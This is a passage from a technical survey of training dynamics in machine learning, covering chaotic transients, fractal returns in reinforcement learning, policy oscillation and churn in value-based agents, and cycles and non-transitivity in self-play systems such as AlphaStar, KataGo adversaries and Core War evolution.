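The exponent became positive as the learning rate rose from 1 to 10. At 0.01 the loss fell steadily. At 7.5 it moved irregularly at first and then converged, and at 20 the network did not appear to learn anything useful. Networks needed the fewest epochs on average to classify 90% of the test images correctly when the learning rate was near 7.5. At about the same rate, the share of starting networks with a clearly positive exponent reached nearly 100%. At learning rates η of 7.5 and 10, the sharpness later settled close to 2/η, so in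 these runs the chaotic phase came before the edge of stability.

The pattern also appeared with other activation functions, in a convolutional network, and on two other datasets. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units showed it too, but its shortest training time was about 20 times longer. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour images, the target was only 30% accuracy.

Ridges could cause part of the measured divergence, as in the double well at η = 0.1. They also push runs apart faster per epoch when the learning rate is higher. Chaos is still the more likely explanation at η = 7.5, because the loss was irregular. If the runs were only rolling off ridges, the loss would fall steadily.

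It is less clear that chaos makes training faster. Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that it helps the network explore, and that training is fastest when this exploration balances ordinary descent. But larger steps could also speed up training without chaos. For a quadratic loss, where training is never chaotic, the fastest learning rate can still lie just below the point of instability. The experiment does not separate the two explanations because it changes the learning rate and the amount of chaos together.

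### Evidence from reinforcement learning

These results come from full-batch supervised learning, in which the training data and the objective stay the same. A reinforcement learning agent usually learns from small random samples, and its data changes with its policy. The claim that its training passes through similar chaotic transients is therefore an inference. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct measurement of a Lyapunov exponent in training a deep reinforcement learning agent.

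The closest evidence concerns sharpness. Iordan and colleagues trained two value-based algorithms on simplified Atari games. DQN predicts the expected return of each action, while C51 predicts a probability distribution over returns. They varied the source of the training data to separate the effect of changing data from the effect of the learning rule.

When DQN learned from a fixed store of a million recorded transitions, its sharpness rose to the stability limit and fluctuated around it, as in supervised learning. This happened whether the recordings came from a trained agent, from the same agent with 30% random actions, or from an agent's training history. When DQN learned from its own play, its sharpness levelled off below the limit, but the loss still became more unstable. C51 showed no consistent edge of stability, and its sharpness went far above the limit when it learned from its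 own play.

Results from supervised learning therefore carry over only partly to deep reinforcement learning, and least clearly when the agent generates its own data. Iordan and colleagues also did not test Adam, the optimiser that most deep reinforcement learning uses.

Measuring an exponent directly would be harder in reinforcement learning than in the digit experiment. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of small changes to networks' starting weights, holds every random factor fixed. But two slightly different reinforcement learning policies can have different experiences even when every random factor is fixed, and the environment can amplify the difference between them before the learning rule updates either one.

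### When the return is a fractal

The environment can also make the objective too rough to follow. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) analyse a single agent with a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. λ is the Lyapunov exponent, per time step, of the agent's motion through the environment, not of its training.

Suppose a small update changes the policy's parameters by δ. The new trajectory separates from the old one roughly as δe^(λt), until the gap is as large as the environment allows. This takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of each reward by the factor

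γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^(−ln γ/λ)

From that point on the two trajectories are effectively unrelated, so the total return can differ by an amount proportional to this factor. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting shrinks rewards faster than the trajectories separate, and a small update has a proportionally small effect. If λ is above −ln γ, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected return J satisfies

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C|θ′ − θ|^α,  α = −ln γ/λ

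for some constant C and all θ′ close to θ. Mathematicians call α the Hölder exponent. A differentiable function satisfies this bound with α = 1, while an exponent below 1 allows a fractal, with new peaks and valleys at every scale.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. A parameter change of one millionth then takes about 138 steps to grow to full size, and a reward at that step still has 25% of its original weight. Making the update 1,000 times smaller only halves the bound on how much the return can change.

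This is a worst-case bound, and not every chaotic environment reaches it. For example, if the reward is constant, so is the return, however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues use a simple, non-chaotic system, in which the agent starts exactly at an unstable point, to show that the bound cannot be improved in general. That example establishes roughness at only one point, so the evidence for fractal returns in realistic tasks comes from their experiments.

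They sampled policies around a randomly chosen one and measured how quickly the variation in return shrank as the samples moved closer together. For an inverted pendulum, it shrank at the rate expected of a smooth function. For Acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated α at about 0.43 with γ = 0.9. If the formula holds exactly there, λ is about 0.24, and raising γ to the more common 0.99 would lower α to about 0.04. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return along the estimated gradient was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ = 0.99.

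Trained policies can have positive exponents too. Besides the chaos in harder tasks described earlier, Young and Pugeault found mild chaos in three simple tasks with policies trained by Dreamer V3, while policies trained with two other algorithms produced stable motion in the same tasks. The chaos therefore depends on the learned policy as well as the environment. The return can be fractal only if λ exceeds −ln γ, so a positive exponent is not enough.

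### What roughness does to gradient estimates

The argument that a single agent improves with every small enough gradient step assumes that the gradient exists. With α = 0.1, the slope between two policies a distance δ apart can grow like δ^(−0.9) as δ shrinks, so it may not approach a limit.

If episodes have a finite length and the environment is differentiable, the gradient exists but can be useless. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the discounted derivative of the last reward can be about 10³⁹. Algorithms that differentiate through a simulator multiply the effects of all these steps. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) cites earlier work in which the variance of such gradient estimates explodes.

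Standard policy-gradient methods add random noise to the agent's actions and make the better-rewarded actions more likely, without differentiating through the environment. This estimates the gradient of the return averaged over the noise, and the averaging smooths out fine detail. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of wavelength ℓ by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). If the wavelength is 0.1, σ = 0.05 leaves less than 1% of the ripple, but σ = 0.005 leaves 95%.

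The 2024 paper tests this by training Hopper to stand at four noise levels. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005, where the landscape stayed rough, and at 5, where the noise was too strong. At σ = 0.05, the return was fractal around the initial policy and smooth around the final one, because the agent had learned to keep the robot stable. Training in a chaotic environment can therefore be erratic at first and still settle.

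The problems of a fractal objective can return late in training if the noise shrinks while the environment is still chaotic, because the smoothed objective then approaches the fractal one. Wang and colleagues argue that a tiny perturbation can then send training towards a completely different policy. They did not measure how fast two runs separate after such a perturbation, so their argument makes chaotic training plausible but does not demonstrate it.

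Value-based methods face a related problem, because irregularities in one state's estimated value spread to the estimates that depend on it. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, point out that noise in the environment can make the expected return smooth even when individual trajectories diverge, provided the probabilities of the possible next states change gradually enough with the current state. This condition fails in chaotic environments that are deterministic and fully observed.

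Smoothing the return can also remove its optimum. In another of the 2024 experiments, an agent had to balance a simulated two-rotor aircraft, which tips over unless both rotors push equally. The system is not chaotic, but the return has a narrow spike at the best policy. The noise averaged this spike away, so when training started from that policy, performance collapsed after one epoch and never recovered.

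## How a single agent can keep switching policies

In the cases described so far, learning failed to settle because of an opponent, large steps or a return too jagged to follow. A single value-based agent can keep changing its policy without any of these, even in a task with five states and no randomness.

In value-based training, an agent repeatedly acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest estimated value, and uses the resulting data to revise its estimates. Most agents are ε-greedy, meaning they pick a random action with probability ε so that they keep trying alternatives. Two common rules for revising the estimates are Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate in the next state, and SARSA, which uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there.

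When the greedy action changes, the data the agent collects changes too. Q-learning with a table that holds a separate value for every action in every state still converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) gives a proof that allows for abrupt changes in the data. Under every ε-greedy policy, an update reduces the largest error in the table on average, so this error is a Lyapunov function however often the policy switches.

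With function approximation, many states share the same parameters, so fitting estimates for the states the agent visits also changes its estimates for states it does not visit. The greedy step then compares the two kinds of estimate as if they were equally reliable.

### An agent that always prefers the other path

Young and Sutton (2020) give a small example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. An agent starts in state A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. The first move earns nothing. The next two rewards are −1 and 1 on the left, and −1 and 3 on the right, so going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 2. The total remaining reward is 0 from B, 1 from D, 2 from C and 3 from E. The agent estimates these totals with only two parameters, using x for both B and E and y for both C and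 D.

Suppose the agent always goes left. It visits B and D, and fits their values exactly with x = 0 and y = 1. But y is also its estimate for C, so going right now looks better, by 1 to 0. After it switches, it visits C and E and fits their values exactly with x = 3 and y = 2. Since x is also its estimate for B, going left now looks better, by 3 to 2. The agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Each time the agent fits the values on one path, its estimates for the other path become wrong.

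Changing the values of D and E changes the outcome, even though going left is still worth 0 and going right is still worth 2. Young and Sutton describe the first three cases below, and the fourth completes the pattern.

| D | E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 and 1: right looks better | 3 and 2: left looks better | The agent switches forever |
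| −1 | −1 | 0 and −1: left looks better | −1 and 2: right looks better | The agent keeps the path it starts with |
| −1 | 3 | 0 and −1: left looks better | 3 and 2: left looks better | The agent always ends on the worse path |
| 1 | −1 | 0 and 1: right looks better | −1 and 2: right looks better | The agent always ends on the better path |

In the third case, training converges reliably to the worst policy available, although the parameters can represent the values along the better path exactly.

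Young and Sutton ran standard algorithms on their three cases, 30 times each. Q-learning kept switching in the first case. In the third, it improved at first and then dropped to the worse path. Young and Sutton also tested two actor-critic algorithms, which learn values but adjust the action probabilities gradually. In the first case, these settled on a mixed policy at which x and y were about equal. The two are equal when the agent goes right half the time, which earns 1 on average, half of what it could get. In the third case, the actor-critic algorithms also ended on the worse path.

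Policy-gradient methods that use only the observed returns avoid both problems because they perform gradient ascent on the expected return J itself. The best policy the network can represent is therefore always a fixed point.

Young and Sutton also trained DQN on versions of the three tasks. With four hidden units, it learned to perform well on all of them. With two hidden units, it could not represent every state's value separately. On the first task, it kept switching policies and lost reward as a result. On the second, every run eventually found the better path, but Young and Sutton do not know whether this would happen in general. On the third, 23 of the 30 runs ended on the worse path and the other seven kept switching.

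### The greedy partition

The first case is easier to follow on a plane with coordinates x and y, where the agent goes left if x is greater than y and right if y is greater than x. This division of the parameter space into regions that each have one greedy policy is called the *greedy partition*. Each region has a landmark, the point that the parameters would reach if the agent kept that region's policy forever. The landmark for going left is (0, 1), where the agent goes right, and the landmark for going right is (3, 2), where the agent goes left.

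If the agent fully evaluates each policy before it switches, its parameters jump back and forth between the two landmarks. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this policy oscillation.

Most reinforcement learning agents change their policy long before they have finished evaluating it. Suppose that after every episode, the agent moves x and y a fraction η of the way towards the returns it has just observed. With η = 0.1 and no random actions, it soon switches between left and right every episode, while x alternates between 1.58 and 1.42 and y between 1.53 and 1.47. A smaller η makes these swings smaller. If η shrinks towards zero slowly enough, both parameters converge to 1.5, but the greedy policy never stops switching. Bertsekas calls this chattering.

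The final greedy policy would be worth either 0 or 2, depending on which episode was last, even though a developer who watched only the parameters would conclude that training had converged.

Bertsekas warns that the policies in such a cycle need not be good, and that it is often impossible to check how far they are from optimal. If every state's estimate is within δ of its true value under the current policy, the policies are guaranteed to eventually come within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of optimal, or within 2γδ/(1 − γ) if they converge. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, these bounds are 198 and 1.98. He adds that both bounds are often too pessimistic. Keeping every state's error within δ is also hard, because training reduces errors mainly in the states that the agent visits.

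Bertsekas also explains that policy oscillation cannot occur with some methods that group states. In those methods, each state has a fixed weight within its group. The example groups B with E and C with D, but its weights depend on which path the agent takes, so the agent can keep switching. With fixed equal weights, the grouped version of the first case has the solution x = 4/3 and y = 2/3. The agent would then stop switching but settle on the left path, which is worth 0.

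### Sliding along a boundary

Richard Sutton listed the behaviour of SARSA with function approximation among the open theoretical questions of reinforcement learning in 1999. The usual way to analyse a noisy learning rule is to average out the noise and study the continuous motion dθ/dt = f(θ), where f is the average update. Gopalan and Thoppe show why this fails here. If the estimates are linear in the parameters, then inside the region with greedy policy a,

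f(θ) = b_a − A_aθ

where the matrix A_a and the vector b_a are averages over the data that policy a collects. The parameters move towards the region's landmark, A_a⁻¹b_a. When they cross into another region, the greedy action changes in at least one state. With two actions and ε = 0.05, the probability of the newly favoured action jumps from 0.025 to 0.975. The data changes just as abruptly, so f is discontinuous at the boundary.

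An ordinary differential equation may have no solution at such a point. Suppose that θ is a single number and that f(θ) is −1 when θ is positive and +1 otherwise. Then θ moves to 0 from either side. It cannot stay at 0, because f(0) = 1, and it cannot rise above 0, because f is −1 for every positive θ.

Gopalan and Thoppe therefore use a differential inclusion, which allows a set of velocities at each point instead of one. Inside a region, the set contains only f(θ). On a boundary, it contains every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. In the one-dimensional example, the set at θ = 0 is the interval from −1 to 1. This includes zero velocity, so θ can stay at 0.

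The same construction explains the chattering in the first case. The velocity is (−x, 1 − y) when the agent goes left and (3 − x, 2 − y) when it goes right. Near the boundary x = y, each of these pushes the parameters towards the other region. The only weighted average that keeps them on the boundary gives both velocities equal weight:

(1.5 − x, 1.5 − y)

The parameters therefore slide along the boundary to (1.5, 1.5). This motion is called a sliding solution, and its weights are the shares of time the agent spends on each policy.

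Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the parameters of linear Q-learning and SARSA follow their differential inclusion in the long run. With probability 1, the parameters converge to a set in which the inclusion can carry them from any point to any other, if arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way. This set can be a landmark or a sliding point, and the theorem does not rule out a cycle. The theorem assumes a shrinking learning rate, non-redundant features, and enough randomness for every ε-greedy policy to keep visiting every state. Q-learning also requires a condition that may fail, and if it does, the result covers only runs whose parameters stay bounded.

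The theorem also assumes that each update uses a state drawn from the long-run distribution of the current policy. In *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step. Gopalan and Thoppe defend the assumption as an idealised version of DQN's replay buffer, the store of recent experience that it learns from.

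### One algorithm, several outcomes

Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate this with a task that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They trained a linear version of DQN whose two parameters could represent the optimal values exactly, and started three runs from the same point, where the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

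The differential inclusion for this task has four resting points. Two are landmarks, one for the optimal policy and one for a suboptimal policy. The third is a sliding point on the boundary between two other policies, and it attracts parameters from both sides. The fourth is also on a boundary but is unstable, so noise eventually drives the parameters away from it. Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that these are the only possible limits. The three runs started at the same point, so random sampling must have sent them to different places. It probably did so early, when the learning rate was still large enough for a few unusual samples to carry the parameters across a boundary.

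In another task of the same size, every path leads to a single landmark, whose greedy policy is the worst of the four possible deterministic policies. Training on this task would still pass any test for convergence. The outcome also depends on the learning rule. In a third task, Q-learning converged to a landmark, while SARSA, with the same features, moved to a sliding point.

### How far SARSA's weights can wander

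Zhang and colleagues ask how large a region SARSA's weights can move around in when they do not converge. Geoffrey Gordon had proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent changes its policy only between episodes. Other researchers had proved that the weights converge to a single point when the policy changes at every step, but only if the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that this condition can force the agent to act almost at random.

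They study linear SARSA with a projection, which shrinks the weight vector back to length C whenever an update makes it longer. Their result has two main conditions. First, the policy must change smoothly, meaning that a change in the weights changes each action's probability by at most L_π times as much. An exact ε-greedy policy violates this condition because its probabilities jump. A softmax policy can satisfy it because it favours actions with higher estimates but changes their probabilities gradually. Second, the product of L_π and the largest possible reward must be small enough to keep a related constant, L, below 1. They also assume that the features are not redundant and that every policy the agent can reach keeps visiting every state and trying every action.

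Under these conditions, there is a point w* such that the expected distance of the weights from w* eventually falls to at most about

6√2 · L(1 + 4C) / (κ(1 − L))

where κ is a positive constant that depends on the task. The projection alone already guarantees a distance of at most 2C, so the theorem adds something only when its bound is smaller than that. If κ were 1 and C were large, L would have to be below about 0.056.

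Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very coarse. It grows with C, and it applies only to the weights, so the policies inside the region could be good or bad. Even for an exact table, their method proves convergence only to a region. The bound is useful mainly because it distinguishes SARSA from Q-learning, whose weights can grow without limit in some tasks unless the projection contains them.

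Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task by Gordon in which the agent chooses between a loss of 2 and a loss of 1, but the states that follow the two choices share one estimate. With a softmax policy close to ε-greedy and a constant learning rate, the estimates kept oscillating. The oscillation stopped when they made the rewards ten times smaller. When they made the rewards four times larger, the estimates still oscillated but stayed bounded, which suggests that the theorem's condition on rewards is stricter than necessary. Each result comes from a single run, without the projection that the theorem assumes.

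It is unclear what a shrinking learning rate would do in Gordon's task. Zhang and colleagues, citing Gordon, write that it only makes the weights oscillate more slowly. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with a suitable schedule, the weights would converge to a point that depends on the run, although the policy might still keep switching.

### Policy churn in Atari agents

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how quickly the greedy policy changes in large networks. They trained DoubleDQN, a DQN variant with 1.7 million parameters, and R2D2, a recurrent agent with 5.5 million, on 15 Atari games with three runs per game. They compared each network with a copy one update older and counted how often the two preferred different actions in states from the agent's replay buffer.

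On average, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. DQN makes about 10 million updates in a full training run, so at a rate of 10% per update, the greedy action in a typical state would change about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one.

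The policy keeps changing after performance levels off. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed the policy in about 5% of states. An agent can keep its score despite these changes because many choices make no difference, such as which way it moves while the ball is far away.

Schaul and colleagues doubt that churn is the policy oscillation described above. That oscillation arises when the approximator cannot represent the values it needs, but their networks should be able to approximate any value function reasonably well. Representing only the optimal values would not be enough to rule out oscillation, since Gopalan and Thoppe's agent could do that and still oscillated. If limited capacity caused churn, larger networks should churn less, but Schaul and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks churned more.

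Another of their experiments counts against oscillation as the cause of churn. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then fixed the policy that collected the data and trained the network to predict that policy's observed returns. This broke the loop between estimates and data, yet churn stayed about the same. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear approximator. They conclude that the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which each update can affect every state.

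Small gaps between action values also contribute, because a slight error can change which action has the highest estimate. Advantage learning, which lowers the estimates of the weaker actions to widen these gaps, reduced churn substantially. The agent still learned successfully with ε set to zero after the start of training.

Reducing the effect of churn on behaviour can hurt performance, because the constant policy changes make the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN performed well in many games without random actions. When Schaul and colleagues kept the random actions but had the agent act with an older copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames, performance fell in some games. With neither random actions nor rapid policy changes, it often collapsed. But the agent needs far less churn than it produces, since using a separate copy of the network only for choosing actions,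 and refreshing it about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the benefit.

These measurements cover value-based agents. Schaul and colleagues suggest that actor-critic agents might churn less, because their action probabilities change more smoothly and many of these algorithms limit how far one update can move the policy. In their preliminary experiment, however, churn also appeared to be high in some actor-critic agents.

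## Cycles measured in self-play with neural networks

Schaul and colleagues measured churn by comparing the top-ranked actions of a network and a slightly older copy. In self-play, developers can also save checkpoints of the network at intervals and run matches between every pair. The resulting win-rate matrix is the main evidence about cycling in networks too large for the theorems to cover.

### Three checkpoints

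Suppose a developer saves an early checkpoint A, a later one B and a final one C. Each row of this invented matrix gives one checkpoint's win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 70% | 50% | 55% |

The average rises steadily across three checkpoints, A, B and C, ordered from oldest to newest. B beats A 70% of the time, and C beats B 70% of the time. But A beats C more often than it loses, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

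A rating can completely hide such a cycle. The Elo system, which comes from chess, converts a 70% win rate into a 147-point lead. A developer who tested each checkpoint only against its predecessor would see the rating rise by 147 points twice and would expect C to beat A in 84% of games, but C actually wins 45%.

If A instead beat C 70% of the time, all three averages would be exactly 50%, and the developer would see the same flat line that three identical checkpoints would produce.

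Win rates against the current version of the agent are even less useful. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a language model trained by playing itself at tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Over 400 training steps, the first player's win rate in self-play rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. Because the same model played both sides, this shows only that moving first became a bigger advantage. The model's average win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. It improved against that opponent, but could still have become worse against others, including its own earlier versions.

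### Separating strength from cycles

A standard analysis splits a win-rate matrix into a transitive part, which reflects overall strength, and a cyclic part. It subtracts 50 points from every win rate and takes the average of each checkpoint's row as its strength, which gives −5 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The transitive part of each entry is the difference between the two checkpoints' strengths, and the cyclic part is the remainder. B leads A by 20 points, 5 from strength and 15 from the cycle, and C's lead over B splits the same way. On strength alone, A would trail C by 10 points, but the cycle adds 15 and puts A ahead by 5. Measured by the sum of squared entries, the cyclic part makes up 82% of this matrix.

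David Balduzzi and colleagues applied this distinction between transitive and cyclic games to self-play in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). In a purely transitive game, an agent that learns to beat its current opponent also gets better against everyone else. In a purely cyclic game, every strategy has the same average result, so beating the current opponent brings no overall progress. Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game, in which the players pick points v and w in a disc and the first player's payoff is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Every point on the rim beats the points up to half a turn away on one side and loses to those on the other. The paper provided a way to measure cycles, but its experiments used small games about dividing resources, so it did not find cycles in large networks.

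The split can report a cyclic part where there is no cycle. Suppose B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and C beats A 98.8% of the time. C ranks above B and B above A, but the calculation above assigns about 10 points to a cycle because win rates cannot go above 100%. Splitting the log-odds of winning instead removes the problem in this example. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Quentin Bertrand, Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel, 2023) argues that real games can be transitive even when a single additive rating fits them badly.

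Counting rock-paper-scissors triplets avoids this problem because it uses only the winner of each pairing. If every pairing has a winner, any longer cycle implies at least one triplet, so the count is above zero whenever the saved checkpoints contain a cycle. However, it gives a 51% win rate the same weight as a 99% one.

Garrido-Merchán recommends ranking a run's checkpoints with α-Rank, which models a population that keeps switching towards strategies that do better. He reads the run's history as a ladder if the ranking concentrates on a few checkpoints and as a cycle if the ranking is uniform, and warns that average win rates are meaningless in the second case. But equally strong checkpoints would also produce a uniform ranking, so a developer also needs to look at the payoff matrix.

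### Noise, forgetting and unfinished training

The cycle in the example depends on A's 55% result against C. If that figure comes from 200 games, its margin of error is about 7 points either way, so C might be stronger than A. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 games.

In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained a network to play simulated badminton through self-play with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Ding then tested frozen checkpoints against 30 opponents saved at regular intervals, playing 200 rallies for each pairing. In parts of the matrix of results, the outcome depended on the match-up, which Ding cautiously calls possible non-transitivity. Thirty checkpoints form 4,060 triplets. If all the checkpoints were equally strong and noise alone decided every pairing, about a quarter of the triplets, or roughly 1,000, would look like cycles. A raw count of cycles is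 therefore weak evidence of non-transitivity without an estimate of how many noise would produce.

Playing more games per pairing makes the comparison between two checkpoints more precise, but it does not show whether another training run would behave the same way. Each policy helps generate the opponents that later policies learn from, so small early differences can change the rest of a run. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), which studies a Chinese card game, separates the uncertainty about a fixed checkpoint from the variation between runs. Ding's ratings cover five independent runs, but the detailed matrix comes from only one.

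Forgetting can produce a genuine triplet even when the game has no cycle. A network that no longer meets an old opponent may lose the ability to beat it because later updates overwrite what it had learned. To check for this, a developer could train C against A for a while. If C learns to beat A and still beats B, then C had only forgotten how to beat A. If C can beat A only by losing to B again, the trade-off probably comes from the game itself.

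Unfinished training is harder to rule out. A run that spirals slowly into an equilibrium can pass through strategies that beat one another in a circle, so a short record may look like part of an endless cycle. Checkpoint spacing can also hide a cycle. If a cycle takes 10,000 updates and the developer saves the network every 10,000 updates, every checkpoint will fall at the same point in the cycle, and the matrix of results between checkpoints will be flat.

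### Training a fresh opponent

All these measurements compare a policy only with saved opponents. To look for other weaknesses, developers freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) calculated exploitability exactly for small games and used newly trained opponents to estimate it for neural networks. In one comparison of four training variants, the new opponent's average return ranged from −12.3 to −11.1, where lower means a more robust policy. The spread between random seeds was about 1.5, so the test could not rank the variants.

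The accuracy of an exploitability estimate depends on how well the opponent exploits the policy. Even an exact value would not identify a cycle, because a policy that has settled on a bad strategy can be as exploitable as one that is passing through it. Developers have to repeat the test at many checkpoints to see whether the same weakness goes away and comes back.

Savcı's results suggest that networks cycle in some games but not in others. The method he studied pulls the policy towards a running average of its past. In tests on five deep self-play set-ups, it helped only where ordinary self-play cycled. These results come from a single preprint by an independent researcher.

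### StarCraft and the spinning top

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described AlphaStar, the best-known attempt to stop a large network from cycling, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They warned that an agent in self-play can cycle indefinitely without making progress, so they trained a league in which the main agents also played against past versions and against "exploiters" trained to find their weaknesses. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

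In a smaller comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained with plain self-play reached a high rating but were more likely to forget how to beat their earlier versions. This matches the pattern in the three-checkpoint example, but it does not establish whether the agents cycled or only forgot. Many later systems have borrowed the idea of keeping old opponents. Ding at first drew opponents mainly from recent checkpoints, but progress tended to level off after about 3 million steps, so Ding used a broader mixture of older checkpoints in the second half of training.

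In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues compare the strategies in a game to a spinning top, whose height represents strength and whose width represents the variety of cycles at each level of strength. The top is narrow among the weakest and strongest strategies and wide in the middle. They found this shape in nine games, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II.

They also proved that the middle can be enormous. In a long game, players can use harmless early moves to reveal which strategies they are following, then let that pair of strategies determine who wins. Players in Go can signal at least 1,000 bits this way, so the game contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof does not show that training would ever visit these cycles. Its strategies lose some games on purpose, which no learner has a reason to do.

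Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang tested the idea on human players in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2022) and found the same spinning-top shape in more than a billion online games. The data cover a population of players at many skill levels, so they show where cycles are possible but not how a single learner moves through them.

### Repeated adversarial training in Go

A Go program can be very strong against ordinary opponents and still be part of a cycle, although there should be few cycles among the strongest agents if the top is narrow. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Human amateurs could beat that opponent, and KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. The three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle,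 with margins far too large for noise to explain.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by alternating between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. After nine rounds, the program defended well against the adversaries it had met, but a newly trained one still won 81% of games. KataGo's developers had instead trained their program on hand-made positions, and a new adversary beat it in 91% of games.

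Most of the new adversaries used variants of the same attack, which Go researchers call "cyclic" because it involves a ring of stones on the board, not a cycle in learning. The program seems to have patched particular versions of one weakness without ever fixing the weakness itself. It was not rotating between strategies and reopening old weaknesses, so this is better described as unfinished training, although nine rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle. Researchers have since applied similar alternating schemes to program-writing, industrial control and the safety training of language models.

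### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent count of cycles. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the language model proposed changes to existing programs, and the system kept the variants that fought best. The winner of the round joined the list of past champions. The system used no gradient updates, so the language model's weights did not change.

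Kumar and colleagues varied K, the number of past champions that each new program had to fight. With K = 1 it faced only the latest one, and with K = 10 it faced all of them. Across 96 starting programs, raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among the champions by 77%. A program that has to beat all the past champions benefits less from a strategy that works only against the latest one.

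The percentage doesn't show how many cycles remained or how many of those came from noise. Battles start from random positions in memory and are very sensitive to small changes, so some narrow wins could have been losses.

The champions also improved while they cycled. Kumar and colleagues measured the share of 317 human-written programs that each champion could beat or tie. This share rose over the rounds for every value of K, including 1. As in the three-checkpoint matrix, strength and cycles can coexist.

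The champions' results against the human-written programs also changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues point out that this apparent convergence is partly built into the method. The tenth champion is only one opponent among ten, so adding it barely changes the task. If their fitted curve continues, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Independent runs did become more alike in how their champions performed, though their code stayed just as varied. The smaller changes to the task do not explain this similarity. The effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

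### Three ways to train a wind-farm controller

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a controller and an adversary, both neural networks, in a zero-sum game. The controller steered two simulated turbines to maximize power output, while the adversary added errors to the sensor readings to reduce it. The controller's reward was its power output relative to a standard strategy.

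They compared three schemes. In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In "synthetic self-play", it trained against all earlier adversaries and against ordinary random errors. In "self-play", both networks learned at the same time. Within each scheme, every controller then faced every adversary in five standard wind conditions.

Here the two sides have different roles, so two controllers never play each other and a cycle of three cannot occur. The smallest possible cycle has four members: two controllers and two adversaries, like the four-step cycle in matching pennies.

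In the arms race, the controllers lost and regained skills. Their output without sensor errors fell to its lowest point at iteration 4 and started to recover after iteration 6, which Quick and colleagues call forgetting and relearning. They also say that the controller from iteration 9 had forgotten how to work without sensor errors. That would be a second loss, but it fits poorly with the recovery they describe. About ten iterations of 250,000 steps each are too few to establish a regular cycle. Controllers trained against all earlier adversaries also forgot how to work without sensor errors after iteration 8.

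When both networks learned at the same time, the reward levelled off with the adversary well ahead. Quick and colleagues say this scheme apparently converged, but they also think that probably none of the three schemes will ever converge. As in rock-paper-scissors self-play, a flat reward doesn't show whether training has converged.

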